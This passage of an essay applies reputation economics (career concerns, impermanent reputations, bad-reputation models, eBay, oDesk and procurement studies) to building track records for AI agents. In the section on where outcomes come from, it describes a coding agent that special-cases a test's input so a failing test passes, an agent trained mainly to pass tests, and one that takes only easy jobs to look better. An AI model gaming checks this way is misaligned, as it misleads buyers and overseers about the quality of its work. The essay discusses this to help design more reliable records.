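Effort need not fade if a seller's ability keeps changing, because old results become less relevant and new ones continue to affect buyers' estimate of that ability. Holmstrom shows that effort settles at a steady level, which is higher when ability varies more and results are less noisy. This level is below the efficient one unless the seller values future income as highly as present income. An AI agent whose operator often changes its model or tools is more like this seller than like a builder with a fixed skill.

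Career concerns also influence which jobs people accept. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a manager privately knows how promising a project is. If it fails, his employer lowers its opinion of him without knowing how doubtful the project looked beforehand, so he stops proposing borderline projects. The employer then expects more of the projects he does propose, which makes a failure more damaging, and he becomes more selective until he proposes nothing. Holmstrom adds that real managers may be bolder, for instance if they know their employer underrates them and want to prove it. Some of this caution would be useful among sellers who bid for work, since it would keep them from taking jobs they expect to fail. But a seller with a good record to protect might also turn down difficult jobs that are worth attempting.

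### Why good reputations wear out

After a hundred jobs, one bad result hardly hurts the builder's reputation, so he can take less care. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004) that this eventually destroys a reputation for working carefully regardless of what pays. In their model, a long-lived seller serves a series of customers who each buy once. Customers believe the seller may be committed to careful work on every job, though he actually does whatever pays best. He can profit for a long time by imitating a committed seller, but customers almost certainly find out in the end that he isn't one.

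The theorem requires imperfect monitoring, meaning that customers see only noisy results. Any result can follow either careful or careless work, but customers can tell which it was from how often each result occurs over many jobs. The theorem also assumes that customers have a single best response to careful work, that an ordinary seller would not choose careful work in a one-off sale to customers who expect it, and that the seller's type never changes.

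To see why, suppose customers never found out that a seller was ordinary. His results would have to keep looking like a committed seller's, and customers would treat him as one. But by then no single result would change their opinion much, so he would gain by skimping. Repeated skimping would make bad results more frequent, and customers would eventually notice. If customers could observe the work itself, one lapse would expose him at once, and the threat of exposure could sustain his reputation forever.

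The theorem doesn't establish how long the decline takes, or imply that all careful work ends once customers know the seller is ordinary. The seller and customers are then in the situation Klein and Leffler describe, where a sufficient margin may still make careful work worthwhile. The lost reputation was customers' belief about the seller's character, which had allowed the seller to earn more than future business alone could support.

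Cripps and colleagues conclude that a lasting reputation needs a continuing source of uncertainty about the seller. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a competent firm may be replaced by an inept one at any time without customers noticing. Customers never become certain that the firm is competent, so a bad result always damages its reputation, and a competent firm can find it worthwhile to keep working hard if the effort required is small enough. But if a new firm took over before every job, customers could learn nothing about the next job from the record, and no firm would work to improve it.

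The incentive also depends on which results customers notice. Wolitzky summarizes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm's present quality depends on its past investments. If customers notice only breakdowns, firms with good reputations invest to protect them, while firms with poor reputations let quality decline and stop investing entirely after a breakdown. If customers notice only breakthroughs, firms with poor reputations invest in the hope of achieving one, then invest less once they have. Cellars are closer to the breakdown case, since people talk about the ones that leak.

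### When concern for reputation makes work worse

Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, model a market where concern for reputation eliminates all gains from trade. A mechanic serves a series of motorists, each of whom comes once. Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the right repair is worth $100 to the motorist and the wrong one costs her $150. An honest mechanic counts his customers' gains and losses as his own, while a dishonest one replaces every engine. Motorists can see which repairs a mechanic has done but not which ones the cars needed.

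Each new engine makes the mechanic look more dishonest, and after enough of them in a row nobody will hire him. Suppose an honest mechanic is one engine away from that point when a car comes in that needs one. If he replaces the engine, he gains $100 and never works again. If he does a useless tune-up, he loses $150 but proves that he is honest, because a dishonest mechanic never does tune-ups. Motorists will then keep hiring him, and he will gain $100 each time. At an interest rate of 5% between customers, those future gains are worth $2,000 today, which is more than the $250 he gives up, so he does the tune-up. He would do the same at any rate below 40%.

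A motorist who foresees this won't hire him at that point, since he will do a tune-up whatever her car needs. His last chance to prove himself therefore comes one engine replacement earlier. The same reasoning applies there and at every earlier step, so no motorist ever hires him, even if nearly all mechanics are honest. This version assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved his honesty. Wolitzky explains that some hiring can occur without this assumption, but the gains to motorists and honest mechanics still shrink towards zero as the mechanic becomes more patient. In Klein and Leffler's model, by contrast, patience makes a seller more reliable.

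Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is reputation bad?*, identify two conditions behind this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and any action that makes a seller worth hiring must also carry some risk of looking like bad behavior. Deb, Pai and Mitchell, in *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, find that reputational incentives can be "exceedingly strong" in a related model, where an expert wants above all to keep a client for as long as possible.

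Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable if customers also have long-run interests. Wolitzky notes that a large enough share of mechanics who always do the right repair, whatever it does to their reputation, also helps. Hiding old repairs doesn't solve the problem. Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, models motorists who see only a fixed number of recent periods. With a long memory the market still fails, because a mechanic with a bad record goes without work for a while, and that gap discourages later customers. With a short memory motorists never learn enough to change their decisions, and no length in between avoids both problems.

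The mechanic has this problem because his record lists what he did but not whether it was right. AI agents could face the same problem. Suppose a coding agent can either patch a fault or rewrite the whole module at greater cost, and buyers suspect some operators of padding their bills. If the agent's record shows only which repairs it made, an honest operator has a reason to favor patches even when the module needs rewriting. Recording whether the faults came back would remove much of that reason.

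## What track records have achieved in human markets

When homeowners can see builders' records, more cellars may stay dry because the better builders get the work (selection) or because every builder takes more care (effort). A rise in average quality could come from either. To isolate effort, a researcher has to compare the same sellers' work before and after their records start to matter. To isolate selection, the researcher has to change what buyers know while the sellers' work stays the same.

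Laboratory games come fairly close to isolating effort. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes two. In a game run by Keser, one player could entrust money to another, which increased the total but let the second player keep an unfair share. In a game run by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, buyers decided whether to send money, and sellers then decided whether to ship the goods. In both games, strangers who could see each other's past behavior trusted more and behaved better. In the buying game, they still did worse than pairs who dealt with each other repeatedly. Selection may explain some of the gain even here, because buyers could withhold money from sellers with bad records.

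### What buyers pay for a good record

On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers could rate each other after a sale as positive, neutral or negative. Next to each item, the site displayed the seller's net score, the number of people who had rated them positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. Many studies compared the prices that sellers with different scores received, and their results conflicted. Most found that positive ratings raised prices, but three did not, and in one study of electric guitars, negative ratings were associated with higher prices. Such comparisons can mislead because experienced sellers may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster and offer better goods.

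Resnick and colleagues avoided this problem by having one dealer, their coauthor John Swanson, sell under several names. Swanson sold vintage postcards and had a net score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots, such as two batches of old Valentine cards. From each pair, he offered one lot, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new identities with no ratings. The two lots went on sale in different weeks, with the same starting price and the same information in a different layout. Buyers got the same service under every name.

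In the 198 usable pairs, the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new identities sold 56%. The established name did better in 81 pairs, did worse in 58 and tied in the rest. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Under a different assumption about lots that sold at exactly the starting price, the estimate rose to almost 20%. Some of this premium may come from buyers' own experience with the dealer. Past customers who had left him feedback made up 24% of the bidders on the established name's lots, counted lot by lot, but only 11% on the new identities' lots.

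The new identities gained up to 17 positive ratings during the experiment, but these had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay. A few negative ratings didn't seem to matter either. The researchers bought goods from three of the new identities and used sham accounts to post one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. In 35 further pairs, the identities with complaints sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

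Buyers had good reason to pay attention to such complaints. In a sample of ordinary eBay sales by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.7% of sales by those with a clean record led to a neutral or negative rating, compared with 2.5% for sellers who already had exactly one such rating. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score, which one or two complaints hardly changed. They cite Cabral and Hortacsu's finding that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

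The same dealer filled every order, so the experiment measured how buyers respond to a record, not whether records make sellers more honest. An 8% premium on a typical $15 lot is about $1.20. A dealer who sells 30 lots a week would earn almost $1,900 a year from it, and at 5% interest that income is worth about $37,000 today. If he lost all of it after a single discovered deception, as in Klein and Leffler's model, he would have no reason to misdescribe a $15 lot. But one more complaint among 2,000 positive ratings would cost him very little. How strongly a record encourages honesty depends on how much business a seller loses after each bad sale, which a comparison between established and new sellers can't measure.

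### After the first negative rating

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time to see what happened after a bad sale. Sellers' weekly sales grew by 5% before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% after it. Later negative ratings did much less damage, but they arrived 25% faster than the first. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

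The drop in sales suggests that some sellers had much more to lose than the postcard experiment implies. That experiment took place before eBay displayed the percentage of negative ratings, and it tested the effect of complaints only on beginners, who had little business to lose.

It is harder to say whether the sellers changed their behavior. Later complaints may have come faster because sellers took less care once they had lost their clean record, or because their work had already got worse for some other reason, which also caused the first complaint. The complaints before sellers left are just as ambiguous. A seller who plans to quit has little reason to be careful, as in the theory of the known last job, but a seller may also quit because customers are unhappy.

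The departure of poorly rated sellers is clearer evidence of selection. It raises average seller quality even if nobody works harder, provided they don't come back under new names.

### Who pays when a software project overruns

*Effectiveness of Reputation in Contracting for Customized Production* argues that online ratings may not work the same way in markets for labor as in shops, because a buyer of custom software has to choose a seller before the work begins, while an item such as a postcard exists before anyone bids on it. The buyer and seller of custom software also need to agree on who pays if the work takes longer than planned.

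Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, collected data on 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that wrote software to order. Olken (2008), in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, explains the argument behind their study. Nobody knows how difficult such a project is until the work starts, and when it overruns, each side can blame the other, so a written contract protects neither very well. The firm bears the cost of an overrun if the contract sets a fixed price, while the buyer pays for whatever hours the work takes if the contract is for time and materials.

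Suppose a firm expects a project to take 1,000 hours at $20 an hour, but it takes 1,300. The firm bears the extra $6,000 cost if it agreed to a fixed price of $20,000, while the buyer pays it if the firm bills by the hour. A fixed price gives the firm a reason to work efficiently, but it also leaves the firm with the risk that the project is unexpectedly hard and lets the buyer make extra demands at the firm's expense. Firms therefore prefer to bill by the hour. Buyers agree to this only if they trust the firm not to waste time, so a good reputation should earn a firm better terms.

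The reputation theory predicts that older firms, firms that have worked for the client before and firms that work for their own parent company will bill by the hour more often. Banerjee and Duflo found that both the contracts and the final split of overrun costs after renegotiation varied with characteristics that plausibly reflect reputation.

This pattern could result from selection or effort. Older firms may get better terms because many bad firms fail before reaching that age, or because older firms have more future work to lose. A returning client may also order a kind of project that both sides already understand, which would make hourly billing less risky regardless of the firm's reputation.

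Better terms can weaken a seller's incentive to correct its cost estimates. A firm that always underestimates its hours loses money on fixed-price work, so it has a reason to improve its estimates. Once its reputation allows it to bill by the hour, its clients pay for the mistakes. Clients can still protect themselves by checking how far the firm's past estimates fell short, but they can't learn this from a record that shows only satisfied customers.

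### Who pays for a newcomer's first test

Buyers can't judge a newcomer by his track record, because somebody has to hire him before he has one. This is known as the cold-start problem. Suppose an established builder leaves a homeowner $100 better off on average. A newcomer is equally likely to be excellent, leaving her $300 better off, or poor, leaving her $200 worse off. Hiring him is worth $50 to her on average, so she chooses the established builder.

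If she hired the newcomer anyway and one job revealed his quality, the next nine homeowners could use what she learned. They would hire him if he was excellent and the established builder if he wasn't, so each would gain $200 on average instead of $100. She would give up $50 and the others would gain an extra $900 in total, but she has no reason to do this.

The newcomer could offer her a discount, since a good record would later let him charge more. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, explains why this often fails for workers. An employer has to explain the job, supervise the worker and bear the delay if the work is bad, and those costs may exceed the pay a beginner can give up. A minimum wage may stop pay from falling far enough, and the law usually doesn't let workers pay to be hired. Employers may also hesitate to cut pay because low pay can attract weaker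 workers. Even where a discount is possible, it does little to identify the good newcomers, because an overconfident builder expects to earn the money back and offers a discount as readily as an excellent one.

Pallais studied the problem by paying for the first jobs herself. She advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs on oDesk, an online market for remote work where employers had to rate each worker from one to five when a job ended. She randomly divided the 3,767 applicants who asked for $3 an hour or less into three groups.

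| Group | Workers | Hired by Pallais | What later employers could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,815 | No | Nothing new |
| Coarse evaluation | 476 | Yes | A rating and a short, uninformative comment |
| Detailed evaluation | 476 | Yes | A rating and, for workers rated at least four, a comment on speed, accuracy, following directions and meeting deadlines |

The ratings reflected how well the workers had done, scaled to match the usual ratings on oDesk. If every job took the planned ten hours, the wages came to less than $29,000. In the two months after the experiment, getting one of these jobs roughly tripled the earnings of workers with no previous experience on oDesk. Detailed comments raised average earnings further, but they hurt workers who had done badly while helping those who had done well.

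Pallais considered whether the workers had become more skilled, or whether employers took the hiring itself as a good sign. Neither explains why detailed comments affected strong and weak workers differently. The timing also counts against the second explanation, because workers did no better while employers could see only that someone had hired them, and their prospects improved as soon as the evaluations appeared.

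The experiment is therefore good evidence for selection, since it changed what employers knew about randomly chosen workers, and employers acted on that information. It doesn't establish that records made anyone work harder. Workers with detailed evaluations later asked for higher wages. They may have learned something about their own ability, or only realized that employers would now pay more.

Pallais also compared oDesk's 74 job categories to test whether the workers she hired had merely taken jobs from equally good ones. Total employment rose, and average wages fell, in the categories the experiment affected most relative to the others. She estimates that, under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market over six months exceeded the cost of the workers' time and her own, even though nobody used the data they entered. This estimate is less certain than the effect on individual workers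 because she did not randomly choose which categories to affect.

Workers could also try to solve the cold-start problem without a sponsor. oDesk offered about 300 skills tests, each with 40 multiple-choice questions, but a test of spreadsheet skills can't show whether someone meets deadlines. Some beginners joined agencies, in which an established worker vouched for them in return for part of their pay. Pallais cites research by Stanton and Thomas, who found that agency members were much more likely to get a first job and earned more in it. This advantage disappeared once employers could see a member's own ratings and no longer had to rely on the agency's reputation.

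A newcomer's prospects also depend on how often buyers discover other sellers' past cheating. Olken summarizes a model by Tirole in which buyers discover it only some of the time. Suppose 80% of sellers have cheated and buyers discover half of them. Two thirds of the sellers who look clean have then also cheated, so an honest newcomer looks like a bad risk. If buyers discover 95% of the cheats, that share falls to 17%. When buyers discover only half, newcomers have little reason to be honest because honest work won't distinguish them, and a bad collective reputation can persist after the original cheats have gone.

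Long before online ratings, some merchants made cheating easier to discover by sharing news about one another. Olken describes Greif's study of one such network, the Maghribi traders, who were Jewish merchants with a common language. A trader who cheated one partner faced punishment by the entire network, and traders under suspicion had to invest in rebuilding their reputations.

### A utility that scored its suppliers

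A large buyer can create track records for its suppliers and decide how much they count. Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, studied an Italian utility that did this with the contractors who maintained its power grid. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) identify the utility as ACEA and date the experiment to 2007.

ACEA had awarded this work to the lowest bidder. It began to score contractors on how well they complied with 136 safety and quality requirements, and announced that future auctions would consider these scores as well as price. Bocconi University reports that past performance would account for 25% of a bidder's total score.

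Contractors complied with only 25% of the requirements at first. Decarolis and his coauthors report in the 2016 version of the study that compliance rose to 80%, while Andreyanov and colleagues report that it rose to 90%. According to Bocconi University, the improvement took place over the year after the announcement. Andreyanov and colleagues report that every contractor improved, that compliance with every requirement rose, and that the gains lasted. The quality of ACEA's own service also rose.

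Of the studies described here, this one gives the best evidence that records increase effort, because every contractor improved. Replacing bad contractors with good ones could only have raised average compliance. The contractors evidently knew how to meet most of the requirements but had lacked a reason to. They can't have misjudged their abilities very badly if a change in incentives alone more than tripled compliance.

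The main comparison is between one company's results before and after the change, so other events in the same period may have contributed. Inspection alone may also have helped, because contractors who learn exactly what an inspector checks can fix those things. They may have neglected things that nobody checked, although the improvement in ACEA's service suggests that the gains were real.

The two versions of the study differ slightly on prices. The 2016 version allows that prices may have risen, but finds that even the highest estimate of the added cost was smaller than the lowest estimate of the benefit from fewer fatal accidents. The 2023 version concludes that the improvement cost ACEA virtually nothing. This is surprising because Klein and Leffler argue that buyers must pay extra for honest work. Contractors may have accepted less profit on current jobs because good scores would help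 them win later ones, and many of the requirements may have been cheap to meet.

Such a system could still keep out newcomers. A newcomer given a score of zero for past performance would have to bid a much lower price to compensate, whereas one given the average score would start level with a typical rival. The rise in compliance among existing contractors does not measure how many outsiders decided not to bid. The same rule could improve incumbents' work and also reduce the competition they face, and the reduced competition might raise prices only years later.

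### How ratings lose information

The utility sent inspectors, but online markets mostly rely on customers' ratings, which are generous. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that eBay sellers received negative ratings only 1% of the time. Before Pallais's experiment, 64% of oDesk's low-wage data-entry workers had a rating of exactly five, and 83% averaged at least four. Written comments were usually one or two positive sentences with little objective information.

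High ratings may mean that most sellers are good, or they may come from reputation inflation, in which ratings rise without the work improving to match. Once five stars is normal, four stars looks like a complaint, and customers who don't want to hurt a seller give five. To detect inflation, researchers need a measure of the work's quality that doesn't depend on customers' generosity, preferably over several years.

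A high rating can conceal weak performance. Pallais gave detailed comments only to workers rated four or higher, and the comments hurt the weak performers among them. Until employers saw figures for speed and accuracy, they had treated these workers as more alike than they were. More detail about each job may therefore help buyers more than a larger number of nearly identical ratings.

Dissatisfied customers can also distort a record by saying nothing. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that about half of eBay's buyers left feedback. Suppose half of a builder's satisfied customers rate him, but only a tenth of the dissatisfied ones do, because they dislike conflict or want to forget the matter. The table compares two builders with 100 customers each.

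| Builder | Dissatisfied customers | Positive ratings | Expected negative ratings | Share of ratings that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 49 | 0.2 | 99.6% |
| Careless | 10 | 45 | 1 | 97.8% |

The careless builder disappoints five times as many customers as the careful one, yet his share of positive ratings is less than two percentage points lower. A homeowner comparing them would probably think them equally good. The builders also learn too little from their ratings, and a careless one who believes he does good work will see no reason in them to change his mind.

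Customers could keep quiet for fear of retaliation when both sides rate each other. oDesk reduced this risk by having workers rate their employers before seeing their own ratings, but the ratings were still very high. Courtesy alone may explain much of this generosity. Resnick and colleagues compare positive feedback after a satisfactory sale to an everyday thank-you.

Sellers can also manufacture ratings. The researchers in the postcard experiment needed only a few purchases and some new accounts to give three sellers bad records, and a seller could use the same method to obtain praise. eBay sellers didn't need sham customers, because the site added the ratings a member received as a buyer to those received as a seller. In an earlier version of their study, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) argue that better sellers have more to gain from building a record through purchases. A seller's score would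 then partly reflect how promptly he paid for things, which is a poor guide to how honestly he describes what he sells.

Whether a few fake ratings are worth buying depends on how soon ratings start to benefit a seller. The new postcard identities got no detectable benefit from as many as 17 genuine ratings. But Livingston, whose study of golf clubs Resnick and colleagues cite, found that the first positive ratings were worth far more than later ones. If that pattern is typical, fraud is most profitable for sellers with no history, and buyers have the least reason to trust short records.

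Requiring a payment for each rating deters fake ratings only if the payer doesn't get the money back. On oDesk, a worker needed a paid job to get a rating and couldn't remove a bad one without refunding the pay. But a worker who hired himself through a second account would get back the wages he paid, minus any fee the site charged.

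## Building a track record for an AI agent

A builder's track record describes one person or firm, whose skill usually changes slowly. An AI agent's record could describe the model, a specific version of it, the model together with its tools and instructions, or the operator. This choice determines which past jobs count as evidence about the next one.

### What the record describes

The model has the longest record because every operator that uses it adds jobs to it. But GPT-5.2's success rate in MarketBench depended heavily on its tools, so a model's average can be far from a particular agent's success rate.

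An operator keeps its track record when the model behind its agent changes, but it could use a record earned with an excellent coding agent to sell a poor bookkeeping agent.

The combination of dated model version, tools and instructions comes closest to what the buyer hires, but it has done the fewest jobs, and a buyer may not know what it contains. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nine let the user choose among models from different companies. For the Breeze agents, HubSpot supplies the platform, OpenAI supplies the model, and the business customer supplies the settings. Failures under one product name may therefore come from different combinations.

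A market can store the details of every job and let buyers group the jobs as they need, so it doesn't have to choose the groups in advance. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes entries that list the agent, the task, the method of checking, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and any later dispute. The format has no separate field for the version of the model or tools, which buyers would also need.

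### What an update does to the old record

An agent can change while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write less. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected. A track record kept only under the model's name would have mixed the coding agent's results with theirs.

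Buyers can hardly detect such a change from a few jobs. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change was the cause, but ordinary variation between attempts could also explain the failure.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheaper way to watch for changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a very short request to 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to possible first tokens of its answer. At six of the ten providers, they found 36 likely changes, slightly more than one per endpoint per year. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks costs 14 cents. The method works only where the provider reveals these probabilities,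 and it doesn't show whether the agent's work has improved or got worse.

Even an update that improves average accuracy can break jobs that used to succeed. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of small open models, each of which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. The old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of a set of short programming tasks, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random word choice doesn't explain the failures. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old version. In the three cases they discuss in detail, this clearly helped only once, by 1.8 points. Larger models may behave differently, but a buyer with one recurring kind of job has reason to retest the agent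 on that job after an update.

Jobs from before an agent was updated still give some information about it, so a buyer can count each of them as a fraction of a new one. Suppose an agent succeeded at 90 of 100 jobs before an update and 12 of 20 since. Counting all jobs equally gives a success rate of 85%, and ignoring the old ones gives 60%. If each old job counts as a tenth of a new one, the estimate is (9 + 12)/(10 + 20), or 70%. The right fraction depends on how much earlier updates changed the results. It would normally be smaller after the whole model is replaced than after a minor edit to the instructions.

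### Copies learn quickly and fail together

A builder who waterproofs ten cellars a year needs twenty years to complete 200. An operator can run 200 copies of an agent and have 200 outcomes by the evening, but these may contain much less information than the builder's. If the copies do n jobs in groups of m similar ones, the record is worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent jobs, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. It is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if all the jobs in a group succeed or fail together. With 200 jobs in ten groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the record is worth only 19 independent jobs.

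Shared failures also matter to buyers who already know the success rate, because an average doesn't show how many failures will happen at once. If 100 unrelated builders each fail on 10% of their jobs and each does one job, about ten homeowners will have a wet cellar, and very rarely more than twenty. But 100 copies of an agent that succeeded on 90% of its jobs over the previous year may all fail on the same morning if they encounter the same unfamiliar change in a software library.

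Hiring agents built on different models helps less than it would if the models failed independently. All six models failed on eight of the fifty tasks that Fradkin and Krishnan gave them in the better-equipped environment, so even choosing the best model for each task in hindsight would have solved only 42. If each model failed half of its tasks independently of the others, all six would fail on only one task in 64.

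Some of this overlap may come from the tasks, not from similarities between the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will often agree, even if they have nothing else in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. In a comparison of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which probably accounts for part of the agreement. Whatever their cause, shared errors make a second agent less useful to a buyer who wants it to catch the first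 one's mistakes.

### How many jobs a record needs

Suppose an agent has completed 18 of 20 jobs, and the buyer begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) uses it for small tests of language models. The estimated chance of success on the next job is

(successes + 1)/(jobs + 2) = 19/22,

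or 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The true rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.70 and 0.97, so the agent may fail on almost a third of its jobs or on one in thirty. The same formula gives an agent without any record a 50% chance. If similar agents usually succeed 80% of the time, a buyer should start closer to that figure.

Telling two agents apart takes many more jobs. By the usual standard, a test should wrongly report a difference between equally good agents only 5% of the time (the significance level) and should detect a real difference 80% of the time (the power). For success rates p and q, each agent then needs about

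7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)²

independent jobs.

| True success rates | Jobs needed for each agent |
|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 59 |
| 90% and 80% | 196 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 |
| 80% and 77% | 2,940 |

The last row roughly matches the damage from Anthropic's instruction to write less, which lowered one test score by 3%. The company withdrew the instruction after four days, and few buyers could have seen enough jobs in that time to notice the drop.

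A buyer who only has to choose between agents needs less certainty. Suppose one agent succeeds on 90% of jobs and another on 80%. After 20 jobs each, the better agent will have the better record 75% of the time, the two will be tied 12% of the time, and the worse agent will have the better record 13% of the time. That is a useful guide for a small job, but an operator should need more evidence to exclude a rival from a market.

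Published comparisons of agents often rest on one run through a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that success rates from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting an improvement of 2 points takes about nine full runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. On a 500-task benchmark, nine runs are 4,500 attempts. Repeating the same tasks averages out the luck in the attempts, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on a buyer's own tasks.

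### Separate records for separate kinds of work

An agent may be good at fixing bugs and poor at checking code for security holes, and a single average can hide that difference. But a buyer who keeps a separate record for each of ten kinds of task needs about 2,000 jobs per agent to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one on every kind. If the records also restart with each update and there are four updates a year, the buyer needs about 8,000 jobs per agent each year.

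Chishti and colleagues propose keeping a separate record for each kind of work. In their invented example, one agent has completed 92% of 500 debugging jobs, and a newer one has completed 85% of 30 security audits, which experts reviewed. For a security audit, their system does not count the first agent's debugging record, and it gives more weight to jobs that are recent or were checked more strictly. They have not tested the system.

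Partial pooling is a compromise in which the other kinds of work count for something. If an agent has s successes in n jobs of one kind and an average success rate of g across all kinds, the estimate for that kind is

(s + k × g)/(n + k),

where k is the number of jobs that the overall average is worth. Suppose the average is 80% and the agent has completed three of five jobs of a new kind. If its success rates for different kinds of work typically differ from the average by 8 percentage points, k is 24 and the estimate is 77%. If they typically differ by 20 points, k is only 3 and the estimate is 68%. The five jobs alone would give 60%.

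In the first case, the buyer needs about 24 fewer jobs of each kind to reach a given precision, or 240 fewer across ten kinds. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that partial pooling gives steadier estimates than either combining all the groups or treating each one separately, especially when some groups have far more data than others. The method can also carry information from an old version of an agent to a new one, or from an operator's existing agents to its next. It works badly if the new kind of work is unlike all the earlier ones, because the similarity among the earlier kinds is then a poor guide to the new one.

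### Where the outcomes come from

More jobs will not correct a record that counts failures as successes. Automatic tests are cheap to run and apply the same standard to every agent, but they check only what their author thought of. A coding agent could make a failing test pass by writing a special case for the one input the test uses, leaving the bug in place for every other input.

Suppose agent A actually completes 80% of its jobs, and the tests wrongly accept 10% of its failures. Agent B completes only 70%, but the tests accept 60% of its failures because its developer trained it mainly to pass tests. A's recorded success rate is 82% and B's is 88%. Recording more jobs would only make the buyer more confident in choosing B, the worse agent. An expert could reveal the problem by carefully inspecting 30 accepted jobs from each agent. About six of B's would turn out to be failures, and probably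 one or none of A's.

Buyers' ratings can reveal faults that no test covers, such as a misunderstood request or code that nobody else can maintain. Users complained about faults in Claude Code before Anthropic could reproduce them in its own tests, though the company at first struggled to distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. But buyers can't report a defect that hasn't appeared yet, and ratings are easy to fake. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that on one public register of agents, a single top rating, which costs about five cents to submit, lifts the median rated agent above a typical trust threshold.

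Independent experts can look for both kinds of fault, but they are expensive and sometimes disagree. An AI judge costs less but has its own bias. Kim and colleagues graded models against other models' answers instead of the correct ones. Each judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The overrating was worse for models from the judge's own developer. Each judge also underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A market that uses a single AI judge should therefore check a sample of its verdicts on each agent against experts' verdicts.

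An agent that accepts only easy jobs will have a good record in a market. A benchmark can expose this because it gives every agent the same tasks. But benchmark answers can be wrong. τ-bench simulates customer service, and researchers found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing those tasks raised the agents' accuracy and made their confidence match their results better. An agent that solves a task correctly but is marked wrong looks less able and more overconfident than it is.

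### What an average leaves out

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of attempts. One always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has an 80% chance on every task. If a buyer gives each agent the same task five times, the first has an 80% chance of succeeding every time, and the second has a 33% chance. Allowing a retry raises the second agent's chance of at least one success to 96%. Retrying doesn't help the first agent, but its buyer could learn which tasks not to give it.

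Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a score called outcome consistency. For a task that an agent solves in a fraction f of its attempts, the score is (2f − 1)². It is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so it doesn't measure quality. With many attempts, the first agent would score 1 and the second 0.36.

In one study, agents built on 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted each task five times on τ-bench and GAIA, a set of research tasks involving web pages and files. Consistency was low throughout, and agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Token use and costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA, so a useful record would list the spread of costs along with the average.

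The study also asked each agent how confident it was after it had finished. Calibration clearly improved in recent models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench and worsened on GAIA for some of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues treat both as part of reliability, because a buyer can check doubtful work before using it if the agent's doubts are informative. Their results come from two benchmarks, with one set of tools for each, and the confidence ratings could not help with bidding because agents gave them after doing the work.

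### What is easier and harder than with people

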